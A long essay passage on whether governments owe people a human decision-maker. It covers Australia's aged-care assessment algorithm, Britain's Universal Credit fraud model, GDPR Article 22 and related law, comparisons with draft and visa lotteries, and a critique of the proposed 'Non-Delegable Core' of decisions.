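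On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report that found the department's administration of the system unreasonable. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He also found that the department had not understood key parts of the law it had created. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* adds that earlier trials and consultations had covered different versions of the tool, and that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed.

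The report called the system a "black box". A year earlier, one of the department's officials had written that it was not one, because independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions were partly right. The system could be explained in principle, but nobody outside the department could follow it because the published rules covered the first two steps of the calculation and left out the equations for the third.

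According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), the Ombudsman did not measure whether the algorithm's results were clinically right. His report therefore doesn't show that assessors would have decided better. He argues that assessors should be able to override the tool because they cannot correct even a plainly inappropriate result, and because checks elsewhere in the system are weak.

The Senate had already passed a bill to change the law in July 2026. Proposed by the opposition senator Anne Ruston, it would require the tool to "support, not replace" the assessor's professional judgement, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment, HelloCare (2026) reports. The bill still needed the lower house's approval. The government has promised an independent review in 2027, and EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges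 Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects to start reviewing decisions in exceptional circumstances in January. A Senate committee has since also backed the change to the law, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

The assessors in this case are also a moral crumple zone. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* criticises the department for blaming them when the tool produced a wrong result. The department may be right that some bad results come from bad answers on the form. But an assessor who enters everything correctly and can see that the result is still wrong is not allowed to do anything more.

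Changing the law will help only if the software and what staff do change too. In 2022, Australia's parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to stop a job seeker's payments after a missed obligation. Nobody added this step to the computer system, which kept cancelling payments automatically. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports the Ombudsman's finding that officials didn't consider whether to cancel the payments either. Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. By then, officials had had this discretion for more than two years without using it.

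### Britain's fraud checks

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag likely fraud in applications for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. Staff then examine the flagged applications and decide whether to pay. The department has tested similar models for other kinds of fraud, such as failing to declare savings.

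If the staff have enough time and an open mind, each decision about payment is a human one. The model only selects which applications get a closer look. But that scrutiny can be a burden for somebody who has no money for food this week. In December 2024, the Guardian reported that an internal assessment had found the model selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that a person always made the final decision.

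This reply answers only part of the problem. Suppose the model selects for review 200 of 10,000 honest applicants from one group and 400 of 10,000 from another, and staff correctly clear all 600. Every payment decision is right, but people in the second group are twice as likely to wait for their money. An official who clears applications one at a time can't see or correct this pattern, because she never sees the ones the model didn't select, so somebody has to check the selection itself.

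Staff may also assume that a selected applicant has probably done something wrong. The department could reduce this risk by mixing in applications chosen at random and not telling staff which are which. Staff would then have to look for evidence of fraud in the application rather than treat its selection as evidence.

### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

The three forms of legal right to a human decision differ in when a person becomes involved and who can insist on it.

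| Right | Who makes the first decision | Who can insist on a person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| To contest a result before a person | The machine | Anyone who objects afterwards | The harm may come before the review |
| To opt out | Whichever the claimant chooses | Anyone who asks in time | People may not know about it, or may face a longer wait |
| Exclusion of machines | A person | Nobody needs to | A nominal reviewer may satisfy it |

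A right to contest is the cheapest option, and it fits the argument from answerability. Green objects that it puts the burden on people after the decision has harmed them. Many don't know they can contest a decision or can't wait for the result. The number of withdrawn requests in Australia may reflect these problems, though people may also withdraw for other reasons, such as getting a new assessment.

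A right to opt out of automated decisions protects a claimant who wants to speak to a person before a decision affects her. The US government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document from 2022, proposed such a right "where appropriate". An opt-out protects values that matter mainly to the claimant, such as being heard, better than it protects values that matter to the whole public.

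Only a rule that excludes machines from the decision could protect the public's stake. Such a rule also helps people who would never object or opt out, but it takes the machine away from those who would prefer it, such as someone who expects an official to look down on her.

### From a French statute to Article 22

France passed the first well-known law of this kind in January 1978. Its data protection act barred courts from using automated personality profiles as a basis for any decision that assessed human behaviour. The rule was looser for public authorities and companies, which could use such a profile but not as their only basis for a decision. These restrictions concerned judgements of character rather than calculations of income.

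The 1995 European data protection directive adopted a version of the milder rule. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things like their work, creditworthiness or conduct. When the European Commission proposed the article, it worried that a computer's results look so objective that officials might give them too much weight and abandon their own responsibility. The Commission was describing automation bias, but the article applied only if no person was involved.

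Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that replaced the directive in 2018, kept the word "solely". It covers all solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not they evaluate someone's personality. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. The exemption for legal authorisation matters most for governments. A legislature can permit an automated system by passing a law with suitable safeguards, so Article 22 works more as a requirement to pass such a law than as a ban on automated government decisions.

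Lawyers disagreed about whether people had to invoke their right under Article 22 of the GDPR or whether it applied automatically. The EU's Court of Justice settled the matter in December 2023, when it treated the article as a prohibition that people don't have to invoke. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

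The ruling makes it harder to escape the law by appointing a nominal reviewer, because what matters is how much the result depended on the score. On this reasoning, Australia's algorithm would count as making the funding decision even though a delegate signs it. But courts will have to work out how strongly a decision must depend on the score for the law to apply. A bank that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 clearly meets the test, but one that refuses a loan after a low score and a careful look at the applicant's income might not.

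German administrative law limits full automation by type of decision. Since 2017, an authority has been able to issue a fully automated decision only if a law allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, which is room to judge whether a vague legal term applies. An office could automate the heating allowance but not the decision whether to excuse a late claim. If it uses automation, it must also consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the system would miss, which would have helped the South African woman with the funeral money.

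The German rule fits several of the arguments for human judgement, which are weakest when a clear rule settles the case. But lawmakers can remove the discretion before automating a decision. Australia's Aged Care Rules set out the criteria for each level of funding so precisely that, in the department's view, assessors have no choice. A rule like Germany's would then protect little, even though such cases still seem to need judgement.

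Since 2018, French law has also allowed authorities to fully automate many individual decisions if they can explain in detail to the person affected how the system works. France's Constitutional Council approved this on the condition that authorities don't rely solely on systems that can revise their own rules without human control. A person must still decide administrative appeals. These rules are close to what Beckman and colleagues recommend on philosophical grounds, but they require the system that makes the first decision to be more transparent.

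### Recent changes in Britain, the EU and Australia

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a rubber stamp is clearly not enough to make it a human decision. But the act permits most solely automated decisions if the people affected receive information about them and can make representations, get a person to intervene, and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, including health data, so an office could automate decisions about a heating allowance more easily than those about a disability benefit.

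Britain has thus largely moved from excluding machines to letting people contest machines' decisions, and much depends on whether people can do so in practice. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in September 2026 that people lack effective ways to challenge decisions that involve AI, according to its announcement, reprinted by WiredGov as *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

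The European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 in November 2025. The new wording would set out when fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. Governments would gain less from this, because they can already rely on authorising laws. Still, a permission with conditions is a weaker statement of principle than a right with exceptions, and courts may interpret it as allowing more automated decisions.

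The member states were sceptical at first. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, would have dropped the Commission's change to automated decisions, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, a report on the German site netzpolitik.org. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations can start once the European Parliament also has a position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

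The EU's separate AI Act addresses deference more directly. It will require that people overseeing high-risk systems can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse the output. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI still scored lower when AI gave them wrong advice.

Australia is considering two opposite approaches. One is a bill that would let computers make what it calls "evaluative determinations" in the country's disability insurance scheme. According to iTnews, these include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement, and forming a state of mind. German law reserves the first two for people. The third is stranger, because the law can treat a program's output as if someone had been satisfied that a claimant needs a wheelchair, even if no one was. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that the bill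 would make automated decisions harder to review, although people's most basic rights were at stake.

Kate Chaney's bill of September 2026 would generally stop federal agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also regulate automation that other laws authorise, so how much it would restrain the disability scheme depends on its exceptions. If both bills passed, one could allow a computer to make a judgement about a wheelchair that the other would generally prohibit.

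### Has the right failed?

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, considers the reasons people have given for the right in Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all of them. He would replace a general right to a human in the loop with legal mechanisms that foster human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop.

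In the aged-care case, involvement before the loop could mean letting clinicians and older people test the algorithm before it determined anyone's funding. Involvement above it could mean giving a named official the duty to monitor the results and the power to suspend the system. Afterwards, people would need an effective way to contest their funding level. These measures would probably have prevented more harm than requiring a person to sign every result.

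Adams-Prassl's conclusion is most convincing about accuracy, where Green's evidence supports him. It is less clear that the right to a human decision has failed to protect dignity or answerability. Australia's assessors did not provide human decisions because the department gave them no power to decide, so their case shows the harm of lacking such a right. Agencies could meet the European version with a nominal reviewer because of the word "solely", but SCHUFA and Britain's new definition have made that harder.

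The dispute is also partly about what to call a human decision. An official who hears a woman's objection, reconsiders her case and raises her funding by A$10,000 is involved "after the loop" in Adams-Prassl's terms, but the official's decision is as human as any other. His proposal would still need such officials, with the authority, information, time and willingness to change the program's decision.

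## Which decisions the arguments cover

Officials with the time and power to change a computer program's decisions cost money, so a government that accepts some of the arguments for human judgement still has to choose where to use them. The arguments don't all support using officials for the same decisions. To compare the arguments, suppose that a program makes each of the following decisions at least as accurately as officials do, and that no person judges the case before the decision takes effect.

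- Tax assessment: the program works out what an employee owes from her employer's and bank's records.
- Automatic grant: the program pays a heating allowance to a household whose income is below the limit.
- Disability refusal: the program weighs a man's scans, diagnosis and job history, and refuses him.
- Parole: the program decides whether a prisoner who has served his minimum term may go home.
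- Removal of a child: the program decides whether a mother permanently loses her daughter.
- Deportation: the program decides whether to deport a man who overstayed his visa 12 years ago, under a law that lets officials spare him because of his family.

The table shows how strong a reason against full automation each account would give if it were sound.

| Account | Tax | Grant | Disability refusal | Parole | Removal of a child | Deportation |
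|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being heard | Weak | None | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Judging the particular case | None | None | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Answerability | None | None | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Respect | None | None | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Role-reversibility | Weak | None | Weak | Strong | Strong | None |
| Public decision | None | None | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |

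Several entries are open to dispute. The argument about being heard is weaker in the disability case than in the parole case because a program that asks good questions and acts on the answers can meet most of the claimant's need for a hearing. The argument about judging the particular case is weak there because the legal test is mostly medical, though it also requires judging what work someone could reasonably do. The argument about answerability is weak only if the claimant can appeal to a person and receive back pay. An appeal helps much less when a man wins it from abroad after losing his home and job.

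The argument from respect gives only a weak reason against automating parole decisions because a court has already authorised the imprisonment, but someone who regards each further month as a new use of force would call the reason strong. The role-reversibility argument gives no reason against automating deportation decisions, since judges who are citizens can't be deported any more than machines can. The public-decision argument gives a strong reason against automating them because deportation settles who may belong to the community in whose name the state acts. Dorfman and Harel might not agree, as their main examples are punishment and war.

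Adding up the entries like votes would be a mistake, because they can overlap. If a judge listens to the mother, weighs what she says and defends the ruling to her, the same conversation gives her a hearing, a judgement of her case and someone who answers for it. Similarly, the five or six weak reasons in the disability case may be one modest reason described in several ways.

### Stakes, force, discretion and permanence

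A decision can be grave because a lot depends on it, because the state uses force, because the law leaves the official a choice, or because nobody can undo the result. These features often occur separately, so "grave decisions need a person" is too simple a summary of the table.

High stakes, force, irreversibility and discretion don't always occur together in government decisions. A health service may refuse a man a drug that would give him five more years of life, without using any force against him. A council uses force when it tows a car from a reserved bay, but the owner loses only $60 and an afternoon. An arts officer who picks one of two choirs to sing at the town fair has complete discretion, but the choice hardly matters and she can pick the other choir next year. A lost-property office that destroys an umbrella after 90 days can't undo it, but the loss is small. A tax authority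 can seize $80,000 and later return all of it with interest, so even a forcible decision with high stakes may be largely reversible. A law that requires the deportation of everyone convicted of certain crimes combines high stakes, force and lasting harm with no discretion.

Judging the particular case matters most when a decision involves discretion, and respect matters most when it involves force. Answerability requires a person to make the first decision, rather than only hear appeals, mainly when the harm can't be undone.

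High stakes alone don't show whether a person or a machine should decide, because they also strengthen the case for the machine. The worse it is to lose a child wrongly, the more important it is to use whichever decider makes that mistake less often.

### Soldiers and visas drawn by lot

States have sometimes made very important decisions without anyone judging the people concerned. In 1969, the US president ordered a lottery among men aged 19 to 25 to choose the next conscripts for the Vietnam War. *Lotteries and Immigration* (Al Hashmi, 2022) describes a lottery that distributes 50,000 American residence permits a year among more than 20 million applicants, so each has about one chance in 400. Some American charter schools also choose pupils by lottery.

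Many people think a draft lottery is one of the fairer ways to choose conscripts, but it would wrong everyone who entered if the absence of human judgement were a wrong in itself. Before 1969, local draft boards judged men individually. Samaha (2009) notes in *Randomization in Adjudication* that different boards used different tests and favoured some men over others who were equally fit. He found no sign that anyone asked a court to condemn the 1969 lottery for relying on chance. Someone did sue because it was not random enough, and a federal judge took the complaint seriously. The 1940 draft lottery had a similar fault. Elster (1987) reports in *Taming Chance* that the organisers used serial numbers from 1 to 9,000, and none between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. Men with other numbers could fairly complain that their chances were unequal, but that complaint has nothing to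 do with whether a person considered them.

American judges are much less tolerant of chance in their own courts. New York's judicial conduct commission barred a judge from office for tossing a coin to decide whether a man should spend 20 or 30 days in jail. Michigan's highest court censured a judge for tossing a coin to decide whether two children would spend Christmas Eve with their father or their grandparents. As Samaha points out, high stakes can't explain the difference, since a conscript may die, while the Michigan coin toss only affected the order of the children's Christmas visits.

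Theories of fair lotteries offer a better explanation. The philosopher John Broome holds that some reasons for giving a person something are duties owed to that person. He calls these duties claims, and he argues that fairness requires us to treat equal claims equally. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* applies this view to two patients with equal claims to one kidney. Giving it to neither would treat them equally but waste the kidney, while choosing one patient outright would treat equal claims unequally. A coin toss is fairer than choosing outright because both patients get the same chance, but it is less fair than an equal outcome because one still goes without. Broome calls the chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

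The political theorist Peter Stone emphasises that a lottery keeps reasons out of a decision. Nobody can rig an honest draw in favour of a friend or against a race, but the draw also ignores good reasons, such as one patient's greater need. *The Luck of the Draw*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributes to him the view that a lottery is appropriate when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones. This is most likely when the claims are equally strong, because then there are no good reasons to exclude.

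Both theories imply that lotteries are suitable for only some decisions. A draft lottery doesn't assess anyone, so being drafted implies nothing about a conscript's character or abilities. But refusing a man disability benefits implies that he can work, which may be false and which there are reasons for and against. Claimants also don't compete for a fixed number of benefits, so there is no excuse for paying only some of those who qualify. Deciding their claims by lot would be as absurd as setting tax rates by lot, an example from a blog post by the radio programme Philosophy Talk.

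This also helps explain the reaction to the New York judge. A jail sentence is supposed to reflect what the offender deserves, so a coin toss is the wrong sort of reason for the extra ten days. In the 1970s, the US Supreme Court similarly objected to death penalty sentencing that resembled a lottery, but it also struck down laws that automatically imposed death for first-degree murder, because somebody had to consider the individual defendant.

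The Michigan case fits less well. According to the official findings, the two sides' arguments were "equally compelling", which is when Broome and Stone would allow a lottery. Samaha thinks tossing the coin was perfectly rational. If he is right, at least some of the demand for human judgement is a demand for its appearance. Elster suspects this is common, and writes that "rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason".

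### Machines that assess people

The lottery comparison refutes the view that something is always lost when a government decision is made without a human judge. The state could still owe people a human judge when its decision depends on an assessment of them. A machine that decides disability claims, unlike a lottery, assesses people.

Justifying the policy is enough when a lottery decides, but an assessment also requires an explanation of each result. A conscript who asks why he has to serve can receive a complete answer: the country needed some of the men, they were equally liable to serve, and his number came up. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, attributes part of a lottery's fairness to the intentions of whoever runs it, and those intentions are the same towards every man in the draw. The director of the disability office can't fully answer a refused claimant by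 justifying the use of the program, because its low error rate doesn't explain why it classified him as able to work.

This gives him a claim to relevant facts, a chance to correct them and a truthful explanation, all of which a good program could provide. He is entitled to a human judge only if he is also owed somebody who believes that he can work and is prepared to defend that belief. The comparison with lotteries shows that the dispute is about whether he is owed this, but it can't settle the question.

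It also suggests that machines should sometimes assess less. Suppose 300 people apply for 100 places in supported housing, and a program scores their need. Sixty score clearly high enough for a place, and the next 80 differ by less than the score's margin of error. Giving the remaining 40 places to the highest scorers among those 80 would present chance as judgement. A lottery would give each of them an even chance, and officials could truthfully tell the losers that they lost by chance. An official who studied the same 80 files closely might do no better than the program at telling the applicants apart.

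Governments can misuse this argument, because claims that look equal often aren't. Al Hashmi doubts that visa applicants ever have quite equal claims, even within a narrow group such as students, since one may have no other way to get her degree while another has several offers at home. Broome allows that a lottery can still be fairer when claims differ, if giving everyone a chance matters more than the risk that a weaker claim wins. Al Hashmi replies that this is plausible for a family heirloom but not for a pill that one child needs to avoid paralysis, and that visas are more like the pill. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, thinks a fair outcome always takes priority over the fairness of having had a chance. If Al Hashmi and Lazenby are right, some existing lotteries treat applicants unfairly by not assessing their claims. But a program that ranked the claims correctly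 would fix this as well as an official would.

### When the decision is good news

Few people would mind if a program paid them a heating allowance without an official looking at their file. Most of the accounts can explain why, since a person needs a hearing, an explanation and someone to blame when the state takes or refuses something, but a household that has received its money has no use for them. But if the citizens themselves had to make every public decision, an automated grant would be as defective as an automated refusal. The lack of concern about automated grants is therefore some evidence that, for benefits at least, people care more about what the state owes the claimant than about whose decision it is.

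An office could act on this asymmetry by letting the program pay the claims it finds valid and sending the rest to officials. If the program paid 5,000 of the 10,000 disability claims, each of the 50 officials would decide 100 claims a year instead of 200, and could spend twice as long on each. But people whose claims go to an official would wait longer, and the official may suspect a claim simply because the program did not pay it. Officials would also pay some invalid claims that the program would have refused.

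A rule that lets machines make favourable decisions but not unfavourable ones works only if a decision is favourable to everyone it affects. Parole favours the prisoner, but his victim may want a person to have considered her safety. Placing a child with her father means refusing her mother. If there are 100 housing places, every grant leaves one fewer for the other applicants. Even a decision about one person may not be clearly favourable, as when an elderly woman receives the fifth of eight levels of home care but believes she needs the seventh. The rule would need to specify whose point of view counts and what the person could reasonably have expected.

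### A claimant who would rather have the machine

Suppose a Muslim woman applies for disability benefit. Several of her friends have met officials who plainly didn't believe them, so she asks for the program to decide her claim. Her fear may be reasonable. Al Hashmi cites Fatma Marouf, who reports that tests have repeatedly found unconscious bias against Muslims, ethnic minorities and other groups whose members often come before immigration judges.

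Stone's argument about lotteries supports her request, and it supports using a good program more strongly than it supports using a lottery. A lottery keeps out an official's prejudice, but it also ignores her medical evidence. A program can use that evidence without using her name or religion, which keeps the prejudice out as long as the program hasn't learned it from past decisions.

If human judgement is valuable because it gives a disability claimant a hearing or shows her respect, the office should let her choose a program when she expects an official to treat her with contempt. Insisting on an official would expose her to that contempt for the sake of something meant to benefit her. If human judgement is valuable to the public, her preference doesn't settle the matter. Criminal courts already distinguish to some extent between what benefits the defendant and what benefits the public.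 A defendant who pleads guilty gives up his trial, but a judge still sentences him, and he couldn't demand a program instead even if he expected the judge to be harsh. With the disability claim, it is hard to see what the public loses if she chooses the program, so the human decision seems to be hers to waive.

In a decision about removing a child, the mother can waive her own hearing but not her daughter's interest in having someone consider where the girl should live. Similarly, a prisoner's waiver would not affect his victim's interest.

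A claimant who chooses the program over an official may still value human judgement. She may have preferred the program only because the office couldn't offer her an official who would treat her decently. She would then still have a complaint against the office after it granted her request. Letting people opt out could even make the underlying problem worse. If 2,000 claimants who distrust the officials move to the program, the office will receive fewer complaints, while prejudiced officials go on deciding the claims of people who never heard they had a choice.

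### The non-delegable core

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should never delegate to an algorithm any decision that determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or requires moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They call these decisions the Non-Delegable Core. They say a person must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding", so supervising from a distance or reviewing the results afterwards is not enough.

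Engin and colleagues argue that someone must bear responsibility for such decisions, and that no algorithm can, however good its results. An earlier paper, *The Non-Delegable Core*, also bases the idea on democratic legitimacy rather than on any lack of ability in machines. Tasioulas's argument from answerability is similar, but he allows courts to weigh answerability against other values, while for Engin and colleagues it rules out automating these decisions.

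The word "or" makes the core very large, because meeting any one of the criteria is enough.

| Decision | Criteria it meets | Accounts that give a strong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax assessment | Coercion | None |
| Automatic grant | None, unless the allowance protects a fundamental right | None |
| Disability refusal | Some moral judgement, perhaps a fundamental right | None |
| Parole | All four, if lost months count as irreversible | Four of six |
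| Removal of a child | All four | Five of six |
| Deportation | Coercion and moral judgement, usually the other two | Five of six |

The core includes the three decisions the accounts most clearly pick out. It also seems to include tax assessments, which the state ultimately enforces by seizing property, and decisions to tow cars or destroy umbrellas. Engin and colleagues presumably don't think an official must decide whether to destroy an umbrella. They leave the exact boundary in each field to later work and take the list of fundamental rights from existing legal traditions, but they give "a single welfare determination" as an example of what the core covers. If that means every benefit decision, the core includes many cases where a fixed rule leaves nothing to judge.

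Engin and colleagues' answer to one objection shows that moral judgement is the criterion that matters most. A critic might say that if people write the rules a system follows, people have made its decisions. Engin and colleagues reply that nobody can write adequate rules in advance for decisions in the core. This is a good reply for parole, where a board may have to judge a kind of remorse or danger that no rule anticipated. It fails for a law that requires deportation after certain convictions, because the legislature has specified the result completely. Yet that decision belongs to the core on their definition, since it is coercive and may be irreversible. The reply works only if every decision in the core requires moral judgement, but they leave that requirement out of their conclusion, where they write that the core applies only if a fundamental right, coercive power or an irreversible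 consequence is at stake.

They have a better answer to the claim that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept that these are real gains, but point out that nobody answers for what a more consistent system does. This supports having a responsible person, but it leaves open whether a large enough gain in accuracy could justify losing one. They say elsewhere that a state also fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives. An office that kept its officials and made 300 more wrong decisions a year as a result would seem to be failing the public in this way.

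Having a person present may also achieve little. Engin and colleagues observe that the better a system performs, the harder it is for anyone to second-guess it. An official who is right 91 per cent of the time, and knows that the program is right 94 per cent of the time, has good reason to accept its answer when they disagree. To make the decision her own, she might have to reach a conclusion before seeing the program's, and keep to it unless she found a fault in her reasoning. The office would then benefit less from the program's accuracy.

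The accounts would better fit a narrower core, limited to decisions that require moral judgement about a particular person and also involve force, a fundamental right or irreversible harm. Parole, the removal of a child and the deportation of the man with a family would qualify, but the tax bill, the towed car and the choir would not. Disability refusals would be borderline, depending on how much the legal test left to judgement and whether a claimant could get by until an appeal. A legislature could easily evade this restriction, as it could Germany's limit on automating discretionary decisions. It could replace the judgement about the man's family with a rule to deport everyone who overstays by more than ten years.
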